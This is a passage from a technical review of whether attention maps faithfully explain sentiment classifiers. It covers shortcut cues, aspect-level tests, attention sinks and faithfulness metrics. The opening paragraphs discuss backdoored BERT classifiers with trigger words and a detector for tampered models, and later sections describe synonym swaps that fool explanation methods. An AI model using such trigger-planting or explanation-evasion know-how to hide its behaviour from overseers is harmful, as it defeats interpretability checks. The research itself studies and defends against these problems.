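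Lyu and colleagues disabled the switching heads to test whether they caused the wrong labels. Accuracy on reviews with the trigger rose by 31 points on IMDB, 23 on SST, 32 on Yelp and 22 on Amazon. On IMDB it had started at about 3%, so roughly two-thirds of the labels were presumably still wrong. The paper calls the switching the main cause of the misbehaviour, which is a stronger claim than these figures support. Disabling heads also blocks whatever else they transmit, so the gain may understate their role, but the trigger evidently affected the output in other ways too.

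The group also built a detector that correctly classified 94% to 97% of models as tampered with or clean, while none of the four rival methods exceeded 73%. The detector first inserts thousands of neutral words into ordinary sentences to find any that flip most of the labels, then checks whether attention moves to those words. A neutral word that flips nine labels out of ten would be suspicious even without the attention check, so the detector's success comes partly from changing the text.

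### Actor names in film reviews

Cues in real data are seldom as frequent as a planted token in every sixth text. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted a much rarer one. They replaced actors' names in IMDB reviews so that one name appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones, and trained GPT-2 to classify the result. Only 72 of the 24,862 training reviews, about 0.3%, contained a planted name. This was enough to do a lot of damage:

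| Accuracy on | Original name | "Positive" actor | "Negative" actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 84.1% | 96.8% | 54.3% |
| Negative reviews | 69.9% | 33.4% | 87.4% |

When planted actor names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every review whose sentiment was the opposite of the one paired with the actor's name in training. A name that appeared in only 0.1% of the training reviews, and matched the label in only 80% of those, still lowered accuracy on such mismatched reviews by 4 points.

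To locate the cause, Eshuijs and colleagues ran the model on each review twice, once with the planted name and once with a random name of the same length, and copied the output of one component at a time from the second run into the first. One attention head in the last layer had the largest effect on the label, and two heads in the layer before it had smaller effects. The main head gave more attention to planted names than to random ones, and its output pushed the prediction towards the name's label. A map of this head's attention would have shown the cue at the right words. The early layers had stored the name's association with a label at the name's position, and the head read it from there.

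Copying only this pathway's activity from reviews with the "negative" name into reviews with a random name reproduced 57% of the name's effect on positive reviews and 69% of its effect on negative ones. Disabling the heads that responded to the names greatly reduced the effect and hardly changed other predictions. So attention to the name was part of the cause, as it was for the trigger words. But Eshuijs and colleagues found the head by intervening in the network, and looked at its attention weights afterwards. Without the intervention, they would have had no reason to pick out this head's attention map, and they warn that attention scores alone can mislead a search for such cues.

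A surface cue can also be the absence of a token. If positive reviews in the training data end in an exclamation mark and negative ones don't, a classifier may call a review negative because the mark is missing. An attention map can't show this, because there is no token to shade. Other explanation methods also handle absence poorly. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared pairs of nearly identical SST sentences, using features that a second network had extracted from the hidden states of GPT-2 small. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their attribution scores reached 0.79 for identifying an inserted sentiment signal and 0.52 for a deleted one.

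## Can frequent words or small changes of wording draw attention away from the evidence?

In aspect-level sentiment analysis, a model has to judge the opinion about one target in a sentence that may contain several opinions. In "The room was small but the service was quick", the opinion is positive about the service and negative about the room. An attention map should highlight "quick" for the service and "small" for the room.

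To make this possible, the attention score has to depend on the target. In a memory network, one of the older designs for the task, each word has a vector $m_t$ for calculating its weight and another vector $h_t$ for the sum. If $v$ is the average vector of the target's words and $M$ is a learned matrix, then

$$s_t = v^\top M m_t$$

The weights and the weighted sum follow from the scores as in a review classifier, and the output layer receives the sum and $v$. If the weights were equal, the sum would be the same for the room and the service, and $v$ could only add a fixed preference for one label, regardless of the sentence. The attention weights therefore matter more here than in labelling whole reviews. This design also has no encoder, so a weight on "small" applies to that word alone.

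### Frequent words and rare ones

In *Progressive Self-Supervised Attention Learning for Aspect-Level Sentiment Analysis*, Tang, Lu and colleagues (2019) argue that attention focuses too much on a few frequent sentiment words and too little on rare ones. In their example, "small" occurs in many negative training sentences about a place, so it gets most of the attention weight and the model learns little about "crowded". The model then wrongly predicts positive sentiment for a place that is crowded at lunch time and negative sentiment for a small area that makes a quiet place to study.

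Sun and Lu's analysis suggests how frequent words could draw attention away from rarer evidence. Increases in a word's attention score add up over all its occurrences in training, so a word that occurs only twice gains little. In one of Tang and colleagues' test sentences, someone complains that a folding chair was uncomfortable. "Uncomfortable" occurred in only two training sentences, and an ordinary model gave it a weight of 0.0056 and labelled the opinion neutral. But the evidence for a general effect of frequency consists of examples like this one. Tang and colleagues do not compare the weights of frequent and rare words over a whole collection.

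A frequent word may mislead a model even if it expresses no sentiment. *Disentangling Bias by Modeling Intra- and Inter-modal Causal Attention* (2025), a paper on sentiment in video, describes a model misled by the word "its", although the speaker also said "bad" and "diabolical". "Its" is neutral, but the training examples containing it had unevenly distributed labels.

To find the neglected words, Tang and colleagues first train a model as usual and run it on every training sentence. If the attention is concentrated enough, they take the word with the largest weight, record whether the predicted label was right, and mask the word. They then continue training on the masked sentences and repeat the process, up to five times in all. They measure concentration by the entropy of the weights, $-\sum_t a_t \log a_t$, which is low when a few words have most of the weight. Their limit for the memory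 network is 3.0, the entropy of equal weights on eight words. (Their worked example implies logarithms to base 2.)

That example is "The place is small and crowded but the service is quick", with the place as the target. The procedure removes "small" in the first round and "crowded" in the second, and the model correctly predicts negative both times. In the third round, the model predicts positive and gives the largest weight to "quick", which is about the service, so the procedure records "quick" as misleading and masks it. The search stops in the fourth round because the weights are too evenly spread. A final round of training uses the original sentences, with a penalty that pulls the weights on "small" and "crowded" towards 0.5 each and the weight on "quick" towards 0.

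Tang and colleagues tested this on laptop and restaurant reviews from SemEval 2014, a public competition for language systems, and on tweets. Besides the memory network, they used TNet-ATT, which has a recurrent encoder. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| | Laptops | Restaurants | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory network, ordinary training | 69.0 | 77.3 | 67.7 |
| Memory network, guided attention | 70.5 | 78.8 | 69.6 |
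| TNet-ATT, ordinary training | 76.1 | 80.3 | 77.5 |
| TNet-ATT, guided attention | 77.6 | 81.5 | 78.6 |

The gains are small, between 8 and 16 more correct answers on test sets of 639 to 1,121 items. But extra training without the penalty had almost no effect, so the guidance itself probably helped. In the folding chair sentence, the weight on "uncomfortable" rose to 0.2940 and the label became correct.

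Tang and colleagues state as fact that the word with the largest weight has the greatest influence on the prediction, a claim that Jain and Wallace dispute. Their own example fits this claim poorly, because the label stayed negative until both "small" and "crowded" were masked. But the two words repeat the same complaint, and the model also changed between rounds, so the example doesn't refute the claim. The higher accuracy shows that guided weights are useful in training, not that the original weights explained the original labels.

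### Changing the opinions about other targets

A model can often identify the sentiment about one target correctly by relying on an opinion about another. Xing, Jin and colleagues (2020) found in *Tasty Burgers, Soggy Fries* that in 83.9% of the laptop test items and 79.6% of the restaurant items, the sentence expresses the same sentiment about every target. A model asked about the burgers in "Tasty burgers, and crispy fries" could rely on "crispy" and still be right.

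To separate the two opinions, Xing and colleagues altered the test sentences. One kind of change reverses the opinions about the other targets, as in "Tasty burgers, but soggy fries". Another adds contrary opinions about new targets, such as a complaint about the service. The correct answer for the burgers remains positive in both cases. These are the accuracies in percent before and after the changes, for five of the nine models:

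| | Laptops, others reversed | Laptops, contrary opinions added | Restaurants, others reversed | Restaurants, contrary opinions added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory network | 82.2 → 79.3 | 64.4 → 56.6 | 84.5 → 73.7 | 75.2 → 60.7 |
| LSTM with attention | 85.9 → 75.6 | 67.6 → 39.7 | 86.3 → 61.3 | 76.0 → 52.3 |
| BERT, not told the target | 88.2 → 42.2 | 73.0 → 34.6 | 89.9 → 57.2 | 80.6 → 30.9 |
| BERT | 93.3 → 71.9 | 77.6 → 71.0 | 91.4 → 83.3 | 83.0 → 79.2 |
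| BERT, further trained on reviews | 93.3 → 83.7 | 78.5 → 75.7 | 92.6 → 81.8 | 86.7 → 80.3 |

Before the changes, the BERT model without the target scored almost as well as the one given the target. The original tests therefore did little to show whether a model had connected the opinion to its target. Models given the target still lost between 3 and 28 points in this table. The most striking number in the paper, a fall of 69.73 points, is for the model without the target. It also comes from a stricter score, which counts an item as correct only if the model classifies the original sentence and all its variants correctly.

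Xing and colleagues also reversed the opinion about the target, which should reverse the answer. On restaurant reviews, accuracy fell from 83.0% to 29.0% for the LSTM with attention and from 90.1% to 63.0% for ordinary BERT. So the models responded too much to opinions about other things and too little to the opinion about the target.

Much of this seems to come from the training data. When Xing and colleagues added altered sentences to the training set, BERT's strict score rose from 50.9% to 65.7% for laptop reviews and from 54.8% to 74.8% for restaurant reviews.

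These experiments show what the predictions depend on, but Xing and colleagues did not measure attention weights. When a model wrongly calls the burgers bad because of "soggy", an attention map might shade "soggy" and reveal the cause of the error. It might instead shade "tasty", if an encoder has mixed information about the fries into the hidden state at that word. In the table, the memory network, which has no encoder, loses less than the LSTM with attention in all four columns. Mixing may be part of the reason, but the two models differ in other ways, and BERT, which mixes information across words thoroughly, mostly does better than the LSTM.

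More recent work still treats the problem as unsolved. *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) finds that, across several collections of real reviews, 50% to 72% of the reviews with more than one aspect give every aspect the same polarity. *When Distributions Shifts* (2025) states that models frequently depend on correlations between the target aspect and the others.

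The name of a target can also become a cue. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which every positive review in the training set mentioned "ambiance" and no negative review did. The model learned to predict a positive label whenever the word appeared. In *DINER*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) try to correct for such links between targets and labels, along with other biases in the annotated data. In *To Labor is Not to Suffer*, Chen, Karimi and colleagues looked for a related bias in five large language models and identified categories of words associated with it.

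Fair test sentences are also hard to make. Rafiuddin, Pavuluri and Sen (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, point out that changing "The trackpad is nice and smooth" to "The trackpad is poor and smooth" leaves a mixed opinion with no clear label. Xing and colleagues had people check their sentences and repair the faulty ones. Rafiuddin and colleagues propose automatic checks instead, but these rely on a sentiment classifier to confirm that only the intended opinion has changed. If other opinions in a sentence affect that classifier's output, it may wrongly accept or reject the sentence.

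### Synonyms that keep the label

The changes in *Tasty Burgers, Soggy Fries* altered the sentence's meaning. In *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022) tried to change the explanation as much as possible while keeping the meaning and the predicted label. They replaced up to 40% of the words with supposed synonyms in five text datasets, including IMDB and Yelp, and tested explanations based on attention, gradient size and integrated gradients. For every model and method, synonyms chosen to change the explanation lowered the correlation between the old and new explanations more than random synonyms did.

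In one film review, the changes included replacing "excitement" with "arousal" and "power" with "wattage". The label and the model's confidence stayed the same, but the correlation between the integrated gradients explanations before and after the changes was only 0.18. So the measures used to judge attention are unstable too.

Attention in transformers seemed more stable than the other explanations. Within BERT, attention changed more easily in the later layers than in the earlier ones, while heads in the same layer behaved similarly. But stability alone does not show that attention is faithful. If a head always put its weight on the first token, replacing a word with a synonym would hardly change its attention map, even though the map would explain nothing.

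Many of the replacements are poor synonyms. The most common include "cinematographic" for "movie", "wicked" for "bad" and "conte" for "story", and in a news item "Clinton" replaced "Rumsfeld". Ivankay and colleagues report that the similarity between sentences mostly stayed above 0.7 on a standard measure where 1 means identical meaning. A later paper, *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (2022), criticises the altered texts as out of context and not fluent. It may be reasonable for a model to treat "wattage" differently from "power" in a film review. The results are also for the worst changes the search could find, so they do not show how much attention would move if a reviewer had chosen other words.

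### When a shift counts against attention

Suppose a classifier labels "A dull, tedious film" negative, with most of the attention on "dull". Replacing "dull" with "lacklustre" moves the weight to "tedious" but leaves the label negative. Ivankay and colleagues regard such shifts as evidence that an explanation is not faithful, because similar texts with the same prediction should have similar explanations. But the classifier may have relied on "dull" in the first sentence and on "tedious" in the second, in which case the attention weights are faithful in both. The shift counts against attention only if another test, such as erasing words, shows that the prediction depended on the same evidence both times.

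Changing the wording is a more realistic test than changing the weights directly, as Jain and Wallace did, because the network calculates both sets of weights itself. But the hidden states change as well, so the unchanged label doesn't show that the weights are irrelevant.

If a new word changes both the attention weights and the prediction, the result is consistent with the weights being a faithful explanation of the prediction, but doesn't prove it. The word may have changed the hidden states, which then changed the weights and the prediction separately.

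The clearest evidence against attention as an explanation would be a prediction that changes when a word is altered, even though the weights stay the same and the altered word has little weight before and after. Suppose an LSTM classifies the sentiment toward the burgers in "Tasty burgers, and crispy fries". It gives "tasty" a weight of 0.8, $\theta \cdot h_t$ at that word is 3, and the other words add almost nothing, so the total is about 2.4 and the label is positive. After "crispy" becomes "soggy", the weight on "tasty" is still 0.8, but the encoder has included information about the soggy fries in the hidden state at "tasty", and $\theta \cdot h_t$ is now −1. The total is about −0.8 and the label is negative. The attention maps would look the same, and neither would show that "soggy" had caused the change.

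The condition about the altered word is necessary because if "tasty" becomes "terrible" and the weight stays at that position, the attention map still highlights the word that matters.

In Zhou and colleagues' beer reviews, swapping "a" and "the" would have changed nearly every label, although the articles received only about a tenth of the attention. But Zhou and colleagues did not measure how the weights respond to a swap, and Xing and colleagues measured predictions but not weights. An experiment that measured both after a change of wording would show how often an attention map misses the word that changed the label.

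### Training attention to resist disturbances

Kitada and Iyatomi (2020), in *Attention Meets Perturbations*, tried to make attention more robust through adversarial training, which exposes a network to deliberately harmful changes while it learns. They did not reword the reviews. At each step, they calculated the small change in the attention scores that would increase the error most,

$$r_{\text{adv}} = \epsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert}, \qquad g = \nabla_{s}\mathcal{L}$$

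where $\mathcal{L}$ is the error, $s$ contains the scores of all the words and $\epsilon$ sets the size of the change. They then trained the network to predict the right label both with the original scores and with the disturbed ones. A second version builds the disturbance from the differences between the words' scores. The table gives F1 in percent, followed by the Pearson correlation between attention and gradients:

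| Training | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.3 / 0.65 | 88.8 / 0.79 |
| Random noise in the scores | 81.9 / 0.53 | 89.8 / 0.63 |
| Adversarial | 81.7 / 0.85 | 90.0 / 0.82 |
| Adversarial, using score differences | 82.2 / 0.88 | 90.2 / 0.86 |

Random noise produced most of the improvement in F1 but made attention agree less with the gradients. A classifier can therefore improve without its attention weights agreeing better with other measures. The improvement in F1 may also be partly due to a weak starting point, since Wiegreffe and Pinter's ordinary LSTMs had already done at least as well as the best of these networks, although with different settings.

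Kitada and Iyatomi interpret the higher correlations as better interpretability. But a network can become less sensitive to small changes in the scores simply by making the differences between them larger. If two words have scores of 2 and 0, the larger weight is 0.88, and narrowing the gap by 1 reduces it to 0.73. If the scores are 8 and 0, the same change leaves the larger weight above 0.999. This may be why adversarial training tended to concentrate the attention on a few words.

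Concentrated weights also affect the gradients. If the weights are held fixed, the sensitivity of the total $\theta \cdot r$ to one hidden state is

$$\frac{\partial(\theta \cdot r)}{\partial h_t} = a_t\,\theta$$

A larger weight therefore makes the gradient larger at the same position, whether it holds "dreadful" or a full stop. This alone could explain some of the higher correlation, even if the network isn't relying on better evidence.

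## Is attention to punctuation in transformers noise or part of the computation?

In an LSTM classifier, a full stop may attract attention because the hidden state at that position summarises the sentence. Transformers also put a lot of attention on punctuation, and there is good evidence for two causes. Some heads put surplus attention weight on a separator or a comma. Others attend to a comma because the model has stored the sentiment of a clause there. The comma can look the same on an attention map in both cases.

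### Separators, commas and full stops in BERT

BERT's input starts with a special marker, and a separator token follows each text. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, ran the model on 1,000 passages from Wikipedia, most of them 128 tokens long and each containing two separators. If BERT spread its attention evenly, the separators together would get about 1.6% of it. In layers 6 to 10 they got more than half. Heads in the early layers often focused on the opening marker instead, and heads in the last layers often focused on full stops and commas.

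Two findings led Clark and colleagues to suspect that attention to a separator is a "no-op", a way for a head to do nothing when its function doesn't apply. One head in layer 8 attends from the object of a sentence, such as "film" in "she praised the film", to the verb, but from words that are not nouns it attends mostly to a separator. Also, more than 90% of the separators' own attention went to separators, whereas they should attend to many different words if they collected information about the whole passage for other heads to use.

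To test this, they calculated how sensitive BERT's error in guessing masked words was to each attention weight. From layer 5 onwards, the gradients for attention to separators were very small, so small changes in that attention would hardly have affected the output. This supports the no-op explanation for separators, at least in a BERT not yet trained to classify sentiment. It doesn't follow that attention to commas and full stops has equally little effect.

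### Why a head needs somewhere to put its weight

Softmax weights must add up to 1, even when none of the tokens is useful to a head. If a head gives all 20 tokens of a sentence the same score, each gets a weight of 0.05, and the head adds an average of the whole sentence to the hidden state it is updating. The head can add almost nothing by giving a high score to one token whose vector contributes very little. If that token scores 6 and the other 19 score 0, it gets about 96% of the weight.

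Such a token is called an attention sink. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, which looked for a way to let chatbots handle endless conversations without running out of memory. When Llama-2-13B processed a 65,000-token book and kept only the latest 1,024 tokens, its perplexity was 5,158. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, and 1 would be perfect.) Keeping the book's first four tokens along with the latest 1,020 reduced it to 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so the meaning of the original tokens hardly mattered. Xiao and colleagues think the first tokens become sinks because every later token can attend to them.

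Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves that softmax transformers need an attention sink to solve one particular task accurately. The input has a start marker, one trigger token and other tokens with random content. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the start marker. Everywhere else it must output zero. If a one-layer model kept some weight on ordinary tokens where it should output zero, it could get close to zero only by shrinking those tokens' vectors to almost nothing, which would leave it nothing to average at the trigger. So as the model's error approaches zero, its weight on the start marker must approach 1 at every position without a trigger. For models with several layers, the proof guarantees a sink only in at least one layer and at some position. ReLU attention, whose weights don't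 have to add up to 1, can solve the task without any sink.

Some attention heads in real models put most of their weight on a default token unless a particular kind of input appears. Ran-Milo cites one in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start marker, and one in Llama 2-7B that is active on computer code but attends to the first token on Wikipedia text. An attention map of the Llama head for a film review would probably highlight only the first token. The heads that Lyu, Zheng and colleagues found in tampered BERT classifiers may be another example. Many of them focused on a full stop or a separator until the trigger word appeared.

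Attention sinks vary between models. In GPT-2, according to *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026), the sink at the first token depends on a learned bias in the queries, the first layer's processing of position, and the structure of the keys that the queries are compared with. Disrupting any of these weakens, removes or moves the sink. But each is absent from at least one other model that still has a sink, so other architectures must produce theirs differently. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that sinks appear, move and vanish during generation in models that repeatedly refine a whole text instead of adding one token at a time. Masking the strongest of these sinks does little harm.

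A sink can also make an attention map look more informative than it is. If no marker precedes the review "Dreadful film, badly acted", a sink at the first position puts the weight on "Dreadful". The map looks plausible, but the same head might put just as much weight on "The" in "The film is dreadful".

### Models with fewer sinks

If sinks exist because a head can't output nothing, giving it another way to do so should remove them. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, added a gate after each head:

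$$y'_i = y_i \odot \sigma(x_i W_\theta)$$

Here $y_i$ is the head's output for token $i$, $x_i$ is that token's current hidden state, and $W_\theta$ is learned. The gate multiplies every component of the output by a number between 0 and 1, so it can shut the head off for one token and leave it on for the next. The table shows how much attention the first token received in models with 15 billion parameters:

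| Gate | Attention on the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Separate for each head | 4.8% |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% |
| Separate for each head, but never below 0.5 | 45.1% |

The most informative result is in the last row, where a gate that can close only halfway leaves the sink almost intact, as one would expect if the sink serves to switch heads off. Sharing a gate between heads is also much less effective, presumably because different heads need to be off at different times. The separate gates produced a cleaner attention map and also improved the model's predictions.

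A cleaner attention map is not necessarily more faithful, though. A gated head can contribute almost nothing without moving its weight to the first token. It could leave a weight of 0.7 on "dreadful" and multiply the result by 0.01, so anyone reporting attention weights from a gated model would need to report the gate values too.

Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) report in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* that gating has since reached production models. Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, uses it in 24 of its 93 layers. The other 69 layers carry a running state of fixed size and have no softmax weights to display. In their own experiments, gating did not reproduce the published reduction in the sink, but changing the training objective removed almost all of the sink. Their models had only about one million parameters, so this is weak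 evidence against the result from models 15,000 times larger.

Researchers disagree about what an attention sink is for. Some regard it as an empty position, others as a place where the model stores information for later use. The token would receive high attention in either case, so attention weights can't show which account is right. That requires examining what information the head takes from the token.

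### Weight times vector

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed a correction for the factor that attention maps leave out. In a transformer, a head first transforms each hidden state and then adds up the weighted results:

$$y_i = \sum_{j} \alpha_{ij} f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (x W^V + b^V) W^O$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight from token $i$ to token $j$, and $W^V$, $b^V$ and $W^O$ are learned. The size of token $j$'s contribution is therefore the length of the weighted vector, $\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$.

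Suppose a head gives a comma a weight of 0.8 and "dull" a weight of 0.2. If the comma's transformed vector has a length of 0.1, it contributes a vector of length $0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.08$. If the transformed vector for "dull" has a length of 2, it contributes a vector of length $0.2 \times 2 = 0.4$. The attention map shows the comma four times as dark as "dull", but the comma's contribution is a fifth as large.

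Kobayashi and colleagues examined BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages and, like the earlier study, found large attention weights on separators, commas and full stops. But the contributions of these tokens were generally small. For separators, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69, so separators with more weight tended to have shorter vectors.

The correction matters for common words in general. Frequent words had shorter vectors (the rank correlation between frequency rank and vector length was 0.75), but they did not receive systematically less attention. BERT apparently limits the influence of "the" and "of" by giving them shorter vectors, so a map that shows only the attention weights will tend to exaggerate their influence.

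Short vectors probably also explain the small gradients that Clark and colleagues found. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the error with respect to the head's output $y_i$, the gradient with respect to a weight is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \alpha_{ij}} = g_i \cdot f(x_j)$$

This is close to zero whenever $f(x_j)$ is very short. The two studies therefore agree, but they are not entirely independent evidence for the no-op explanation.

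The case is also weaker for punctuation than for separators. For commas and full stops, the correlation between weight and vector length was only −0.25, so many commas could have both a large weight and a long vector. Length is also an imperfect measure of importance for sentiment, because it ignores direction. Suppose a comma and the word "film" each have a weight of 0.3. If the comma's vector has a length of 0.5 and points straight towards a positive label, it adds 0.15 to the positive side, while a vector for "film" with a length of 2 adds nothing if it is at right angles to the sentiment direction.

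### Sentiment stored at commas

Tigges and colleagues directly tested whether a comma's vector contains sentiment by deleting their sentiment direction at the commas. They used Pythia-2.8b, a GPT-type model with 2.8 billion parameters, and added "Review Sentiment:" to the end of SST sentences. They kept only sentences that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. The losses of 76% and 36% of above-chance accuracy are therefore drops of 38 and 18 percentage points. The "score gap" in the table is the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong labels.

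| What they removed | Fall in accuracy (points) | Fall in score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment direction, all tokens | 38 | 71% |
| Sentiment direction, commas only | 18 | 18% |
| Random directions, all tokens | under 1 | under 1% |
| Everything specific to the sentence, commas only | 19 | 17% |

The last row shows the effect of replacing each comma's state with the average comma state from the whole dataset. This hurt performance about as much as removing the sentiment direction alone, which suggests that sentiment was nearly all that the commas contributed to the task. The control with random directions shows that the drop wasn't simply due to disturbing the model.

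Tigges and colleagues conclude that nearly half of the effect of the sentiment direction passes through the commas. The share is nearly half when the effect is measured by accuracy (18 of 38 points), but only about a quarter when it is measured by the score gap (18% out of 71%). Either share is large for tokens that express no sentiment, and the researchers did not select sentences in which the commas came right after an opinion.

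A second experiment used short stories. In one, John hates parties and Mary loves them, both are invited to a gala, and the model has to say whether John feels excited or nervous. Each story had a twin with the preferences reversed. The researchers ran the model on one story and replaced the vectors its attention heads read with those from the story's twin, while holding all the attention weights fixed. Replacing the vectors for the whole phrases about parties, including the commas, shrank the score gap by 75%. Replacing only those for the words before the commas shrank it by 38%, and replacing only those for the commas shrank it by 37%. So the commas mattered about as much as the words. Because the weights were fixed, the attention maps were identical before and after the change.

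The stored summaries mattered more as the text after them grew longer. When Tigges and colleagues ended each phrase with a full stop and inserted irrelevant text after it, the effect of the full stops relative to the phrases rose from 0.29 with no extra tokens to 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22. If this holds for ordinary reviews, heads that decide the label at the end of a long text may rely more on punctuation than heads that process a single sentence.

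Punctuation contributed little in BERT, but some of the Pythia heads attended mainly to the comma after the phrase about the right person. They still did so when the researchers multiplied the attention weights by the length of the vectors, following Kobayashi and colleagues. Unlike BERT's separators, these commas contribute substantially by this measure. The BERT figures are averages over every head and all kinds of text, which could hide a few heads that use commas as summaries. The architecture may also matter. Classifiers normally use the state of BERT's special marker to represent the whole text. A GPT-type model has no such marker and can only look back, so the punctuation after a clause is a convenient position for a summary.

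### Pushing attention towards function words

If commas hold useful summaries, a model might do better by attending to them more. Dangal and Shakya tested this in a July 2026 preprint, *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, by adding a constant $\delta$ to the attention score of every article, preposition and punctuation mark before the softmax, in all layers and heads. They then checked whether attention had shifted and whether the models had become better at using context to predict words.

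With $\delta = 2$, attention to these function words rose by 16% to 24%. The percentages are relative to a low starting point: in OPT-1.3B, for example, the average weight on function words five tokens back went from 0.0113 to 0.0131. The effects on prediction were:

| Model | Effect of more attention to function words |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No significant change |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | No significant change |
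| OPT-1.3B | Better at short distances, worse at long ones, about zero overall |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | Worse by up to 5 points, but in only two runs |

Inserting new commas worked better than raising the attention to existing tokens. In GPT-2, a comma placed between two content words, roughly where a clause might end, lowered the probability of a word 80 tokens later by 0.007, while inserting random content words lowered it by 0.029. Part of the difference may be due to position, because the random words went into random positions. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, the commas moved the correct word up the model's ranking. Dangal and Shakya conclude that function words help through what their hidden states compute, not through the attention they receive.

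The second half of that conclusion goes too far. In a transformer, a comma's hidden state can affect the prediction at a later token only through attention, so its summary would be useless if no head attended to it. The experiment supports only the claim that increasing attention to all function words in all heads doesn't help. This isn't surprising if the heads that can use a comma's summary already attend to it and the summary wouldn't help the others.

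The intervention was also fairly weak. Adding 2 to a score multiplies its exponential by about 7.4, which should make a small weight several times larger unless function words already had around four-fifths of the attention. The rise was at most 24%, which suggests that something limited the effect. The check also covered only tokens five positions back, whereas many of the null results concern distances of 40 to 90. The models had between 124 million and 3.2 billion parameters, and the texts came from Wikipedia. The study is a useful warning against treating the amount of attention as a measure of influence, but it doesn't show what commas do in sentiment analysis.

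### How to tell a sink from a summary

Deleting a punctuation token doesn't show whether attention to it is noise or part of the computation. Removing a comma that stores the sentiment of a clause can change the label, but so can removing a sink, because the attention it received then has to go to other tokens. In Llama-2-13B, the damage from removing sinks was severe enough to raise perplexity to 5,158. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that many of the heads that specialise in sinks seem to be expendable, yet removing the start marker can badly damage a model that has learned to rely on it.

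It is better to leave the token in place and change what it contains. A sink has much the same content in every text, so replacing its state with an average one should make little difference. A summary loses what it recorded about this particular review. The table gives the results one would expect from this and three other tests:

| Test | Sink | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about a different person or target in the same text | The weight stays where it is | The weight moves to the punctuation after the relevant clause |
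| Multiply the weight by the length of the transformed vector | The contribution is small | The contribution is usually substantial |
| Replace the token's state with the average for that token | The label rarely changes | Accuracy falls |
| Copy in the state from a review with the opposite opinion, with the weights frozen | The scores hardly change | The scores shift towards the opposite label |

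The first test requires only attention maps, but it works only for texts with more than one target. The second is also easy to run, but it can mislead because length does not indicate direction. The last is the most convincing because it shows both that the token contains sentiment and that later parts of the model use it.

The result applies to a particular head, not to commas in general. Each head in a layer transforms the comma's hidden state with its own matrices, so one head may get almost nothing from it while another gets the sentiment of the preceding clause. Many published attention maps average the weights over heads, which hides this difference.

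## How well does attention explain the sentiment predictions of recent language models?

*ICE*, a March 2026 preprint by Basu and Chakraborty, tested attention maps averaged over all heads and layers in seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. It used 500 texts each from IMDB and SST-2, the two-label version of SST. The models complete a prompt containing an instruction, such as "Classify sentiment", and the review.

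### Keeping a fifth of the tokens

The test keeps the 20% of tokens with the most attention and removes or replaces the rest. If those tokens matter most, the prediction should stay much the same. But almost any fifth of a long review might preserve the prediction, so Basu and Chakraborty repeat the procedure with 50 random sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that preserve the prediction less well than the high-attention tokens do. At 50%, choosing tokens by attention works no better than choosing them at random.

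They measure how much of a prediction survives with

$$R = \frac{s(\text{kept}) - s(\text{empty})}{s(\text{full}) - s(\text{empty})}$$

where $s$ is the prediction's score for the altered text, for a prompt with no text in it, and for the original text. In their example, "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" scores 0.78 and an empty text scores 0.50. The attention map picks out "gorgeous" and "seductive". With everything else deleted, these two words score 0.72, so $R = 0.22/0.28 \approx 0.79$. They beat 46 of the 50 random sets, a win rate of 92%.

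Another version of the test replaces the deleted words with words from other reviews. The text becomes "gorgeous a seductive an", the score drops to 0.61, and $R$ drops to 0.39. The win rate is now 68%, although the attention map and the original prediction have not changed.

The example simplifies the procedure by keeping two of the five words instead of a fifth of them. Five words make only ten pairs, including the chosen one, so a win rate of 92% is about the highest possible for such a short text. It is still weak evidence by itself, since a random choice would do this well in about one text in ten. The results below are averages over many texts.

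The comparison with random sets is the most useful part of the method. Removing words usually damages a prediction, so a measure of the damage can look impressive for any choice of words. In a related test, Basu and Chakraborty removed steps from a model's written reasoning instead of words from the review. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on SST, the raw score was 0.86, where they counted anything above 0.5 as a success, but the win rate against random removals was only 20%. (Serrano and Smith had already compared attention with random erasures in 2019, though without this kind of significance test.)

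### Short and long reviews

These are attention's win rates in percent:

| Model | SST-2, deletion | SST-2, replacement | IMDB, deletion | IMDB, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (1.5B) | 60.6 | 52.4 | 44.0 | 38.3 |
| LFM2 (2.6B) | 45.4 | 45.5 | 50.3 | 49.4 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 53.2 | 52.7 | 71.3 | 91.8 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 53.2 | 51.5 | 52.5 | 75.3 |
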